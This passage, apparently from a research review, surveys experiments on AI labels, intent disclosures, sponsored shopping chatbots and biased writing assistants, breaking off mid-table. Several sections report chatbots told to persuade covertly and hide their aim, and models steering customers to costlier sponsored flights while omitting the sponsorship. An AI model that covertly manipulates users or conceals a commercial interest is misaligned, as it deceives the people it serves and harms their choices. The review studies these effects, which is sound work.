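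The word "expert" in the AI label may have offset some distrust of machines, and the experiment had no plain "AI-generated" label for comparison. The messages also relied on facts and evidence about policies that few people had strong views on. Unlike participants overall, older participants found the messages less persuasive with the AI label than with the human label.

### Talking to an AI or to a person

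In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), telling people that they were talking to an "expert" rather than an AI did not significantly change how much a chatbot persuaded them. The 955 participants each discussed a belief of their own with the chatbot, which argued against it. About half had chosen a conspiracy theory, and the others had chosen another belief that most experts reject. Confidence fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs.

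The deception only partly worked. In comments at the end, 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

A newer experiment with a similar design found a large difference. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied 554 people in the US and UK, who discussed a Covid-19 conspiracy theory that they believed. The chatbot either appeared as an AI or posed as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. A control group chatted about the fire service instead. Compared with the control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.9 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person. The researchers had predicted the opposite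 because they expected people to be less defensive with a machine, but participants rated the supposed human as more neutral.

Some of this difference may come from whom the researchers excluded. They dropped 87 people from the human group who doubted that their partner was human, which left 182, and dropped nobody from the AI group for a similar reason. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If those 87 had not changed their minds at all, the average fall in the human group would have been about 8.8 points instead of 12.9, compared with 7.1 in the AI group. This extreme assumption would remove most of the difference.

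Ballot and colleagues suggest other reasons why their result differs from the earlier one. People may care more about the source when their own health is involved, and they may have become warier of chatbots by the time of the second experiment. Boissin and colleagues mention some support for a human advantage in a 2025 working paper, where AI-written corrections of false claims were more persuasive when attributed to a human expert.

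In both experiments the chatbot argued against poorly supported beliefs, so a label that made it less persuasive would have left people more mistaken. Both experiments also compared a chatbot labelled as AI with one presented as human, whereas a labelling law would add an AI label where there was none. Gallegos and colleagues tested the effect of adding a label and found no change in persuasiveness.

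### Lower accuracy ratings, but the same opinions

Labels have a clearer effect on how accurate a text seems. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which 4,976 people in the US and UK rated news headlines. In the first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.7 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.3 points. The AI label lowered ratings of true and false headlines by about the same amount. Wrongly labelling headlines by human journalists as AI-generated also reduced their credibility.

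Readers discounted everything that carried the label, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones.

The second experiment suggested that the label lowers ratings because people seem to assume a labelled article involved no human work. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and used AI to improve its style, or had chosen the topic and sources and used AI for a first draft. With either explanation, the label had no significant effect. It lowered ratings only when participants read that an AI had chosen the topic and written everything, or when they got no explanation.

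Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested the effect on a more representative sample. In mid-2024, they surveyed 3,861 British adults chosen at random from postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with the line "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence", next to a small AI icon.

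| Outcome | Scale | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy of the article | 5 points | −0.16 |
| Interest in learning more about the policy | 4 points | −0.10 |
| Support for the policy | 5 points | −0.02, not significant |
| Concern about misinformation online | 5 points | −0.01, not significant |

The label reduced perceived accuracy by only about 4% of the scale's range. The result for support is hard to interpret, because the researchers did not ask about support beforehand and had no comparison group that read no article. If the article changed few minds, the label had little persuasion to reduce. Gallegos and colleagues measured opinions before and after, so their study is better evidence that labels do not reduce persuasion.

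Lower persuasiveness ratings are weak evidence that disclosure protects audiences. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of earlier research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that people's ratings of a political message do not reliably predict how much it changes their views.

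The penalty may also depend on how familiar people are with AI. Half of Wang and colleagues' participants first read a short, neutral explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect on perceived accuracy was 0.16 points smaller in that group. At the time, 53% of those asked said they had heard little or nothing about the technology, or weren't sure. If unfamiliarity caused the penalty, it should have shrunk since then. But Ballot and colleagues suspect that disappointing experiences and bad press have made people more suspicious, and no study here has repeated the same test over several years.

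### Labels on fake photographs

People treat a photograph, unlike an argument, as evidence that something happened. Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels on misleading AI-generated images that had circulated online, such as pictures suggesting that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while being arrested. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post, with or without a label below the image. They said how likely they were to share the post, answered some unrelated questions, and then said whether they believed the post's claim.

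Every label reduced belief. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered it by 0.14 standard deviations, a label saying that the image was false lowered it by 0.23, and one saying that someone had manipulated the image lowered it by 0.27. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and 0.2 is usually considered a small effect.) In the second experiment, a label saying both that the image was AI-generated and that it could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

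Every claim was false, so these reductions protected people, unlike the lower ratings for true headlines. But the effects were modest, even though people saw only one post and had nothing else to distract them. Some said they had missed the label at first. The plain "AI-generated" label also made no clear difference to whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. People share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as amusement.

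People read more into some labels than others. According to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on images, earlier participants took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading, but took "AI-generated" to describe how it was made. A platform that used the stronger terms for all AI-generated images would therefore mislead people about the harmless ones.

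False content may still influence people who notice a warning about it. The belief research that Cain drew on found that evidence can keep influencing people after it has been discredited. In a 2010 study by the psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, cited in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?* (Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues, 2022), explicit warnings reduced the continued influence of misinformation but did not eliminate it. Video could be especially hard to set aside, since it seems to show the event itself. Warnings about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos, can also make people more likely to think that real videos are fake, according to research described by Altay and Gilardi.

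### What people infer from a missing label

Platforms cannot label everything. If some false stories carry a warning, readers may assume that stories without one have passed a check. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this effect and showed that even perfectly rational readers would be subject to it.

Suppose there are 80 headlines, half of them true. Fact-checkers examine three-quarters of them, make no mistakes and put warnings on the 30 false ones they find. Of the 50 headlines without a warning, 40 are true, so a reader who sees no warning should be 80% confident that a headline is true, up from 50%. If the fact-checkers examine only a tenth of the headlines, the figure is 53%. If they also mark the true headlines they check, an unmarked headline is one that nobody has checked, and the reader's confidence in it should stay at 50%.

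Pennycook and colleagues tested warning labels in two experiments. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "disputed" warning, modelled on Facebook's, on half of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warnings lowered the average rating of the false headlines that carried them from 0.220 to 0.187, but raised the average for the other false headlines to 0.229. Ratings of true headlines rose by a similar amount. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing warning meant, about a fifth said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

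The second experiment used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture. The 1,568 participants had said they were willing to share political content on social media. The table shows the proportion of headlines they would consider sharing.

| Headlines | No warnings | Warnings on three-quarters of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 16.1% |
| False, without a warning | 29.8% | 36.2% |
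| True, without a warning | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The warnings still reduced the sharing of false headlines overall, from 29.8% to about 21%, because most false headlines carried one. If less than about a third had carried one, the increase in sharing of unlabelled false headlines would have outweighed the benefit, assuming the increase stayed the same size. It would probably have been smaller, since readers have less reason to trust an unlabelled headline when few have been checked. In a third group, the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, and the implied truth effect disappeared, as the theory predicts.

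AI labels do not seem to have the same side effect on text. When Altay and Gilardi labelled only half of the AI-generated headlines, ratings of the unlabelled ones did not change significantly. Readers can infer from a missing "AI-generated" label only that a person wrote the headline, which most of them probably assume anyway. Photographs could be different, because viewers might take a missing label as a sign that the event really happened. Wittenberg and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

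### The price of admitting to AI use

Honest users of AI may lose some trust when they disclose that use, as honest advisers did when they disclosed a conflict of interest. In a US study by Toff and Simon, which Altay and Gilardi describe, readers' trust in news articles was 3.6 percentage points lower when the articles were labeled as AI-generated, although readers did not rate them as less accurate or less fair. Most of this difference disappeared when the articles also listed the sources the AI had used.

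AI labels can also reduce trust in individuals. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with profiles of Airbnb hosts. People had written all the profiles, but the researchers presented some as AI-written. Readers trusted those hosts less when they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI writing, but not when they believed an AI had written every profile. Perhaps a host who uses AI seems lazy or evasive only in comparison with hosts who wrote their own profiles.

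These hosts had not admitted anything themselves, so the experiment can't show whether people give credit for honesty. But it suggests that when labels are voluntary, a host who admits to using AI risks losing guests to one who uses it secretly, which gives both a reason to keep quiet. Explaining what the AI did could reduce the penalty for admitting its use, as it did for headlines when readers learned that a journalist had stayed in charge.

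Lower trust doesn't always change what people do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which people rated a source of advice as less competent after learning it was an AI, but were just as willing to use the advice or share it.

### Labels on slanted news

News labels can identify a source's political leaning as well as what kind of source it is. In 2020, Spinde and colleagues compared such a label with two other aids. They gave 985 Americans a slanted article about abortion or gun laws from a liberal or conservative outlet, without naming the outlet. They combined the three aids at random, so a participant could see more than one. The label was a bar after the article that placed its source on a scale from left to right. Another aid was a warning before the article that began "Beware of biased news coverage" and explained how one-sided wording can influence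 readers. The third highlighted biased phrases in the text and briefly explained them.

The warning and the highlighting made readers rate the article as slightly more biased. The warning accounted for about 1% of the variation in ratings and the highlighting for about 2.5%. The left–right bar helped readers recognise the article's political position but had no significant effect on how biased they rated it.

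None of the aids changed attitudes to abortion or gun laws in general, but the articles had not clearly changed those attitudes either. Most people already have firm views on both subjects. The result is therefore not strong evidence that warnings fail. A fairer test would use an article that does persuade people and check whether a warning reduces its effect.

Readers also saw less bias in articles that agreed with their politics, and none of the aids reduced this difference. The experiment included no balanced articles, so it can't show whether the warning would also have made readers see bias where there was none.

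People in these experiments read what the researchers gave them. Outside the laboratory they choose their own news, and a label might change what they choose. Spinde and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Munson, Lee and Resnick, who gave people a browser widget showing whether their news reading leaned to one side. People who got this feedback went on to read slightly more balanced news. This is a change in real behaviour, which most labelling studies do not measure, but it does not show that people's beliefs became more accurate.

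Surveys about sharing are probably informative about real platforms too. Pennycook and colleagues cite research in which the political headlines that survey participants said they would share were also shared more on Twitter. A red "FALSE" stamp would therefore plausibly reduce sharing there, but people scrolling through a feed would be more likely to miss a small label.

### When it helps to know the source

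An identity label is most useful when people do not already know what the source is and knowing it should change what they believe. A realistic fake photograph meets both conditions. Mitrevska and colleagues describe a large study in which people could tell AI-generated portraits from photographs no better than chance, and training barely helped. Once viewers learn that software generated a picture of an arrest, they no longer have reason to treat it as evidence that the arrest happened. The same should apply to a customer review or a patient's story, which is worth little if no customer or patient wrote it.

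Viewers who depend on the label also cannot tell when it is wrong. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces, some of them mislabeled. Brain responses did not clearly differ between real and generated faces, but they varied with the labels. The study measured attention and early processing, not trust, so it is unclear how often a wrong label would change someone's mind.

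A policy argument may meet only the first condition. Many readers in Gallegos and colleagues' study did not know who had written the message, but its facts and reasoning were equally good whoever the author was, so ignoring the label may have been reasonable.

Even without a label, people usually know that an ordinary chatbot is an AI. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 98–99% of people knew they were talking to an AI with or without a label. A label inspired by Article 50 of the EU AI Act left the chatbot's persuasiveness practically unchanged, while a notice about the chatbot's intent and instructions cut it by half. Similarly, a client who learns that software recommended a fund still does not know whether the software's owner earns 5% on it.

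## Experiments that warn people a system is slanted or sponsored

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice about a chatbot's intent succeeded, but two other large studies published in 2026 found no clear benefit from warnings. One tested a warning about a sponsored shopping assistant, and the other tested a warning about a biased writing assistant.

### Showing people a chatbot's instructions

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked 1,500 UK adults for their views on one of 60 policies. Each person then discussed the policy with a chatbot, which the researchers described as outreach from a campaign in favour of it. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that this was its goal.

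One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card before the chat, with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they were about to talk to a chatbot. A third group saw the same card with an added intent disclosure, which said "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", named the position it would argue for, and warned that it had been told to hide its aim. The disclosure also quoted the chatbot's instructions. Both cards stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the main point throughout the chat.

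| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 |

The results rule out an effect of the AI label larger than about two points in either direction. Afterwards, 98% of people remembered the label, so few had overlooked it. Fewer people (79%) remembered the intent disclosure, and the researchers estimate that it had a somewhat larger effect on those who did.

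The intent disclosure seems to have worked by making people argue back. Those who saw it were more aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and reported looking harder for flaws in its arguments. In the chats, 15.5% of them openly disagreed at least once, compared with about 7% of the other groups. They were not clearly angrier, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they were not simply ending the conversation early. This fits the idea of persuasion knowledge, but participants answered the questions about arguing back after giving their final opinion, so the experiment can't prove that arguing back caused the smaller shift in opinion.

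The experiment also can't show that people ended up with better opinions. The chatbot argued for 27 positions that leaned Conservative and 23 that leaned Labour, and the estimated effect of the disclosure was in the same direction for all 60 policies. The disclosure therefore probably made people resist some good arguments along with the bad ones. Some resistance was reasonable, because the instruction to persuade with facts can make a chatbot less accurate. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues that gave an older model the same instruction, 62% of the chatbot's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But people can't work out which claims are false just from knowing that a chatbot is meant to persuade them. Discounting what the chatbot says protects them only if its position deserved less support than its arguments would otherwise have won.

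The effect may also be smaller in ordinary use. The researchers chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, and people may stop paying attention to a notice they see every day. Some participants had read that the chatbot's goal was to change their mind, and may have been reluctant to admit that it had.

### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after the experiment ended. It requires companies that provide chatbots and other AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI. It does not specify a design, and the card and banner in the second group met the requirement prominently.

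Most people already know this about an ordinary chatbot, and nearly 30% of those who saw no notice even remembered seeing an AI label.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest learning from a separate EU regulation on political advertising. It requires a political advertisement to name its sponsor and, if the advertiser uses personal data to choose the audience, to explain the main criteria. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but a similar rule could require companies to add a chatbot's purpose and instructions to the AI label.

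Companies would have reasons to resist disclosing their intent. People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for organisations that use them, so a campaign that disclosed voluntarily would lose both influence and goodwill. A campaign that had to disclose could still describe its purpose misleadingly, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

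### Search results with the slant marked

A warning also worked in an older experiment on search engines. For *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) built an imitation search engine with 30 real web pages about the 2015 UK election. Half the pages favoured David Cameron, the Conservative prime minister, and half favoured his Labour opponent, Ed Miliband. The 3,600 participants read short, neutral biographies, said who they would vote for, searched for up to 15 minutes and then answered again.

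Everyone had access to the same pages, so the bias was only in their order. Some participants saw all the pages favouring Cameron first, and others saw all those favouring Miliband first. A random third of participants got no alert. Another third read in a banner that the rankings were biased and which candidate they favoured. The rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate that page favoured.

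| Alert | Increase in supporters of the favoured candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 39.0% |
| Banner | 22.1% |
| Banner and a mark beside each result | 13.8% |

The first figure means that for every 100 people who supported the favoured candidate before searching, 139 did afterwards. The more detailed alert removed almost two-thirds of this increase. It also led people to spend more time on lower-ranked pages, especially from the 16th result onwards, where the marks showed that the pages began to favour the other candidate.

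Another group saw results that alternated between the candidates, and this prevented the shift altogether. Like a ban on commissions, alternating the order removes the slant, so nobody has to correct for it. This was easy here because there were only two candidates and independent raters had already scored every page. When a question has many possible answers, people may disagree about which order is balanced.

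About 86% of the participants were in the US, so most were choosing between politicians they could not vote for. They were probably easier to influence than British voters, and perhaps easier to protect as well.

### A shopping assistant with sponsors

Warnings helped much less when people were choosing a book. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US and offered them one book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored", so these were no better or worse on average than the others. Shoppers used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot based on one of five leading models.

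The researchers measured how many people chose a sponsored book. They also asked whether people had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The last column shows the average share of these answers that were right, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
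| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The fourth row shows the results when the researchers warned people in advance that the chatbot would promote some products and labeled each one "Sponsored". This doubled the score for identifying promoted books, but the share of people who chose a promoted book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

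The warning may still have had some effect. The researchers designed the experiment to detect differences of about 10 points, and the margins of error allow for anything from a 12-point reduction to none. The two groups also took part in separate studies, about three weeks apart. Even a 12-point reduction would have left the chatbot with most of its influence, since only about 20% of people would pick a sponsored book by chance.

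Telling the chatbot to hide its persuasion reduced sales of sponsored books by much more than the warning did, because the chatbot then wrote less about those books and tailored its praise to the shopper less often. A seller in this experiment would therefore have sold more sponsored books by disclosing the sponsorship than by trying to conceal it.

The evidence that the persuasion hurt anyone is less clear. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers revealed which books had sponsors, the share of people keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups that had used a persuasive chatbot. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and the labels, which suggests that they had not fully understood what the chatbot was doing.

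### A writing assistant that takes sides

Some AI tools influence people without talking to them. An early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it influenced both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

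*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) tested whether warnings stop a biased assistant from changing people's opinions. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, participants wrote about social issues such as the death penalty while an assistant offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, and most did not notice the bias or its influence. Neither warning people beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the effect.

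The suggestions had more influence when they appeared during writing than when people read them as ordinary text, so part of the effect came from writing with the assistant, not just from its arguments. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It found that people who write with an AI assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more on judging and developing the assistant's. A writer who knows that the assistant is biased may still be working mainly with its ideas. Copying can't fully explain the effect, because Scientific American reports that opinions shifted even among people who used none of the suggested text.

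The warning may also have been too vague. Scientific American describes it as a warning about possible misinformation, so people would not have learned from it which side the assistant favoured. A biased suggestion may contain nothing false, so someone watching for errors could easily accept it.

### Why the results differ

The table shows how much of the system's influence each notice removed. For the books, it counts only choices of sponsored books above the 20% expected by chance.

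| Experiment | What the notice revealed | What people were doing | Influence removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, AI label | The chatbot was an AI | Discussing a policy | None detected |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, intent disclosure | Its position, methods and instructions | Discussing a policy | About half |
| Epstein and colleagues, banner | Which candidate the rankings favoured | Searching | 43% |
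| Epstein and colleagues, detailed alert | Which candidate each page favoured as well | Searching | 65% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Which books the chatbot would promote | Choosing a book | 14%, not significant |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The assistant might be biased or misleading | Writing | None detected |

The evidence is strongest for making notices specific, because two of the experiments compared a more specific notice with a less specific one, with everything else the same. In both, the more specific notice worked better. Epstein and colleagues also describe an earlier study of vaccine searches, in which general warnings about misleading information had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts.

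But the book labels were specific too. They marked every sponsored book, and most people still chose one. The labels did not show how the chatbot was steering them. Salvi and colleagues found that sponsored choices were most closely linked to the chatbot's flat or discouraging descriptions of the unsponsored books. A shopper could see the label, ignore the praise for a sponsored book, and still think the others were dull. To correct for the slant, shoppers would have had to think better of the unlabeled books. In some conversations the chatbot even presented sponsorship as a sign of quality, much as readers of the home-improvement blog seemed to take a payment as a sign of expertise.

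Timing explains less, because the policy and book experiments both warned people in advance and repeated the notice while they used the chatbot, but had quite different results. Telling people afterwards seems to be a weak remedy. It did not help the writers, and when Salvi and colleagues revealed the sponsors, only about one in seven of those who had kept their book gave it up. This fits the older research on discredited evidence.

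People's ability to act on the warning probably mattered more. In the policy experiment they could argue back, and in the search experiment they could click on pages that favoured the other candidate. Book shoppers could question the chatbot too, but the researchers had asked them not to look up the books elsewhere, so nearly everything they knew about the alternatives came from the chatbot that was steering them. The writers could draw on their own knowledge, but the assistant kept showing them its ideas as they worked.

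People who discounted the chatbot's arguments about a policy also had an opinion to return to, which they had stated minutes earlier. Someone choosing among thousands of unfamiliar books has no earlier opinion of them. A client who hears "I earn 5% on this fund" may not have one either if they know nothing about other funds.

The difference between opinions and choices could also matter because moving a slider back towards your earlier opinion takes no effort, while rejecting a recommended book means finding another. Since the sponsored books were as good as the rest, many shoppers may have seen the label and reasonably decided they didn't mind. A warning might do more if the sponsored product were clearly worse or more expensive. None of these experiments tested that, and none varied the task while keeping the notice the same, so these explanations remain tentative.

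### Does it help to spot the slant yourself?

People who notice a bias may still be swayed by it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot given liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. In one task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money among four public services. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' share by 5.5.

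Of the people who talked to a biased chatbot, 54% correctly said afterwards that it was biased. The chatbot influenced them about as much as it influenced people who had not noticed the bias, with no significant difference in either task. Fisher and colleagues caution that the study may have been too small to detect a difference. They also could not randomly assign people to notice the bias. People who saw the most blatant arguments may have been both more likely to notice the bias and more exposed to it, which would hide any benefit of noticing.

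Surprisingly, Epstein and colleagues found that among people who saw no alert, the few who complained of biased results moved further towards the favoured candidate than the others did. Their support for him rose by 68%, compared with 37% for the rest. Perhaps some of them saw that most of the top results favoured one candidate and took this as a sign that he was better. With the banner, the pattern disappeared, and people who complained of bias shifted by 17%, compared with 24% for the others.

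The banner therefore seems to have helped even people who did not mention bias, whose shift was 24% instead of 37%. Some of them had probably noticed it, since the researchers counted people as noticing bias only if they said that something about the results had bothered them and used words such as "biased" or "skewed". But people can learn from an explicit alert that the pattern comes from the ranking and is not evidence about the candidates, which they can't learn just by noticing the pattern.

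### Whether an assistant reveals its sponsors

In the policy and book experiments, the researchers controlled the notices, but a company might leave it to its assistant to mention a sponsor during the conversation. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models handle this by having them help customers book flights. The instructions encouraged, but did not require, the models to favour airlines that paid the booking company a commission.

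When they had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much, 18 of the 23 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the customer asked to book with an unsponsored airline, and many models brought up a sponsored alternative anyway. When they did, they omitted the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, but the price only 21% of the time. The researchers found no false statements about the flights themselves.

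Models that treated customers well did not always disclose sponsors. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive sponsored flight only 28% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the leading models. But when it mentioned a sponsored alternative to a customer who had asked for another airline, it left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but these results are a good reason to put the notice in the interface, where it doesn't depend on what the model says. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice, for example, appeared on the survey page even though the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose.

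Users can also protect themselves by changing what they ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight experiments with twelve models and added a user request of about thirty tokens. As the title suggests, the user asks for a table, which makes it harder to leave out a cheaper option or its price. This removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The exception was harmful sponsored products, such as the predatory loans in Wu and colleagues' experiments, where comparing options offers little protection.

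This result concerns what models recommend, not what people choose, but it suggests a way to improve warnings. A notice that says only "this assistant earns commission" leaves shoppers to guess how to respond. Adding "ask it to compare all the options and prices" gives them something practical to do. Nobody in these studies tested such a notice on real shoppers.

### How much harm could a notice prevent?

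A notice can't remove more influence than the system has. Suppose one chatbot has a slight slant that moves its users' opinions by 2 points out of 100, while another argues forcefully and moves them by 20. A notice that halved both effects would prevent a shift of 1 point with the first chatbot and 10 points with the second, so there is a much stronger reason to put a notice on the second.

Even a good notice will leave some influence in place, because people can be moved by arguments they know are meant to persuade them. People who saw Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure of persuasive intent still shifted by 6.3 points. The researchers also cite earlier work suggesting that disclosure adds little when the intent to persuade is already obvious.

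A 2-point shift could still matter if it moved millions of people in the same direction, and an assistant might slant its answers on many subjects. Covert influence can also be substantial, at least when people have no firm view. In the book experiment, the chatbot that hid its persuasion raised the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 27% to 41% in a single session.

A warning can do little good if the slant itself has little effect. It could harm people more than the slant does if they start to discount the assistant's accurate answers too.

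## Telling users about training data: experiments and current practice

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice told people a chatbot's goal, but a notice about training data requires readers to work out for themselves how the data might have changed the answers. Most experiments on such notices have used systems that read faces or assess loan applicants. In the largest set of experiments, most people did not realise that unbalanced training pictures could produce a biased system.

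### Do people notice skewed training data?

Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar built a prototype of an AI system that was supposed to recognise emotions from faces. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three online experiments, with 769 people in total, in which they showed participants pictures the system had supposedly learned from. In one version the happy faces were white and the sad faces were Black, so a system trained on them could learn to treat race as a clue to mood. Another version had only white faces, so the system would have no examples of other races to learn from.

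Participants then said whether they thought the system treated all racial groups equally. According to Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most noticed no bias. People typically noticed it only when the system made biased mistakes, reading white faces correctly and Black faces wrongly. They then ignored the training pictures and judged the system by its results.

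The third experiment had equal numbers of Black and white participants. Black participants were more likely to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black. Perhaps people look more closely at data that portrays their own group negatively.

Nobody told participants that the pictures were skewed, so these experiments don't show how people would respond to being told directly. They also can't fully separate noticing the skew from understanding its effect, because someone who saw the pattern but didn't realise it would affect the system could have given the same answer as someone who missed it.

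### When facts about the data raise trust

An earlier experiment with a similar prototype found that telling people about training data can influence them, though not always to their benefit. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people a sample of faces with the labels that volunteers had supposedly given them, such as "happy" or "sad". The system learns by matching pictures to labels, so it tends to copy any mistakes in the labels. Half the participants saw only correct labels, while the others saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong. Some participants then saw the system classify four new faces, and in the biased version it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong.

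Correct labels raised the credibility of the training data by about 3 points on a seven-point scale, and this raised trust in the system. Among people who saw biased results, in which the system failed on every Black face, correct labels no longer made the system seem more competent. But they still made people more willing to act on its judgements, by an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 points among people who saw no results.

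Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have dismissed two errors as a one-off. The experiment also measured willingness to act only through a survey, about a system that nobody needed to use. It did show how easily people can misread a notice. The researchers told some participants that labeling a few pictures themselves was optional, but 96% of them thought they had to do it.

A later study by the same researchers, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024), tested how 597 people responded to signs of diversity. Participants expected the system to be fairer, and trusted it more, when they saw that the training pictures or the people who labelled them were racially diverse. As with the expertise cue in the blog experiments, people treated a fact about how something was made as a sign of its quality.

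People can also draw sensible conclusions about training data if someone sets out the important facts. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) wrote question-and-answer pages about the data behind four fictional systems, covering how the data was collected, whom it described and what was wrong with it. The pages for a bail system and a facial expression system described data with warning signs, such as small or unbalanced samples, while those for a university admissions system and a speaker recognition system described fairly balanced data.

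| Median rating by 27 participants | Balanced data | Data with warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6 to 42) | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system (4 to 28) | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Comfort with the system (1 to 7) | 5 | 4 |

One participant saw that most of the people in the admissions data came from Canada and predicted that the system would favour Canadians. Correcting for a bias requires this kind of reasoning, because it identifies the direction of the bias. Participants with no background in machine learning gave ratings similar to those of participants who had studied it.

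These readers had unusually good conditions, however. They spent about half an hour on the four explanations and the accompanying questions, while a researcher waited to interview them. The warning signs always concerned the same two systems, so some of the difference in trust may reflect what people think of computers that help decide who gets bail. The study had no group without explanations, and five of the 27 participants said that simply having an explanation made them trust the systems more.

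Anik and Bunt had first tested their pages on 17 other people. They understood the information about who had created and funded a dataset but rated it low on usefulness, so the researchers removed it. The people in these interviews seem to have thought of flawed data mainly as a technical problem, not as something a funder or developer might have an interest in shaping.

### Stating the bias outright

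Telling people that a model is biased should save them from having to find the bias in the data. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* by asking 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Participants first saw ten applicants, each with a prediction from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. The model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Participants then read a disclosure and assessed ten more applicants.

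The disclosure gave both percentages, said that the women's rate was only about 65% of the men's, and explained that a fair decision-maker should keep the ratio at 80% or higher. The model used the applicant's gender directly for some participants and the applicant's university for others, which stood in for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Some of this second group also learned which colleges mostly admitted women. Separately, some participants saw a chart of how much each fact about an applicant had affected the prediction.

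Stating the bias without a chart had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured, whichever way the model was biased. The table shows the other results for the model that used universities.

| What people received | Saw the model as less fair | Treatment of women in their decisions |
|---|---|---|
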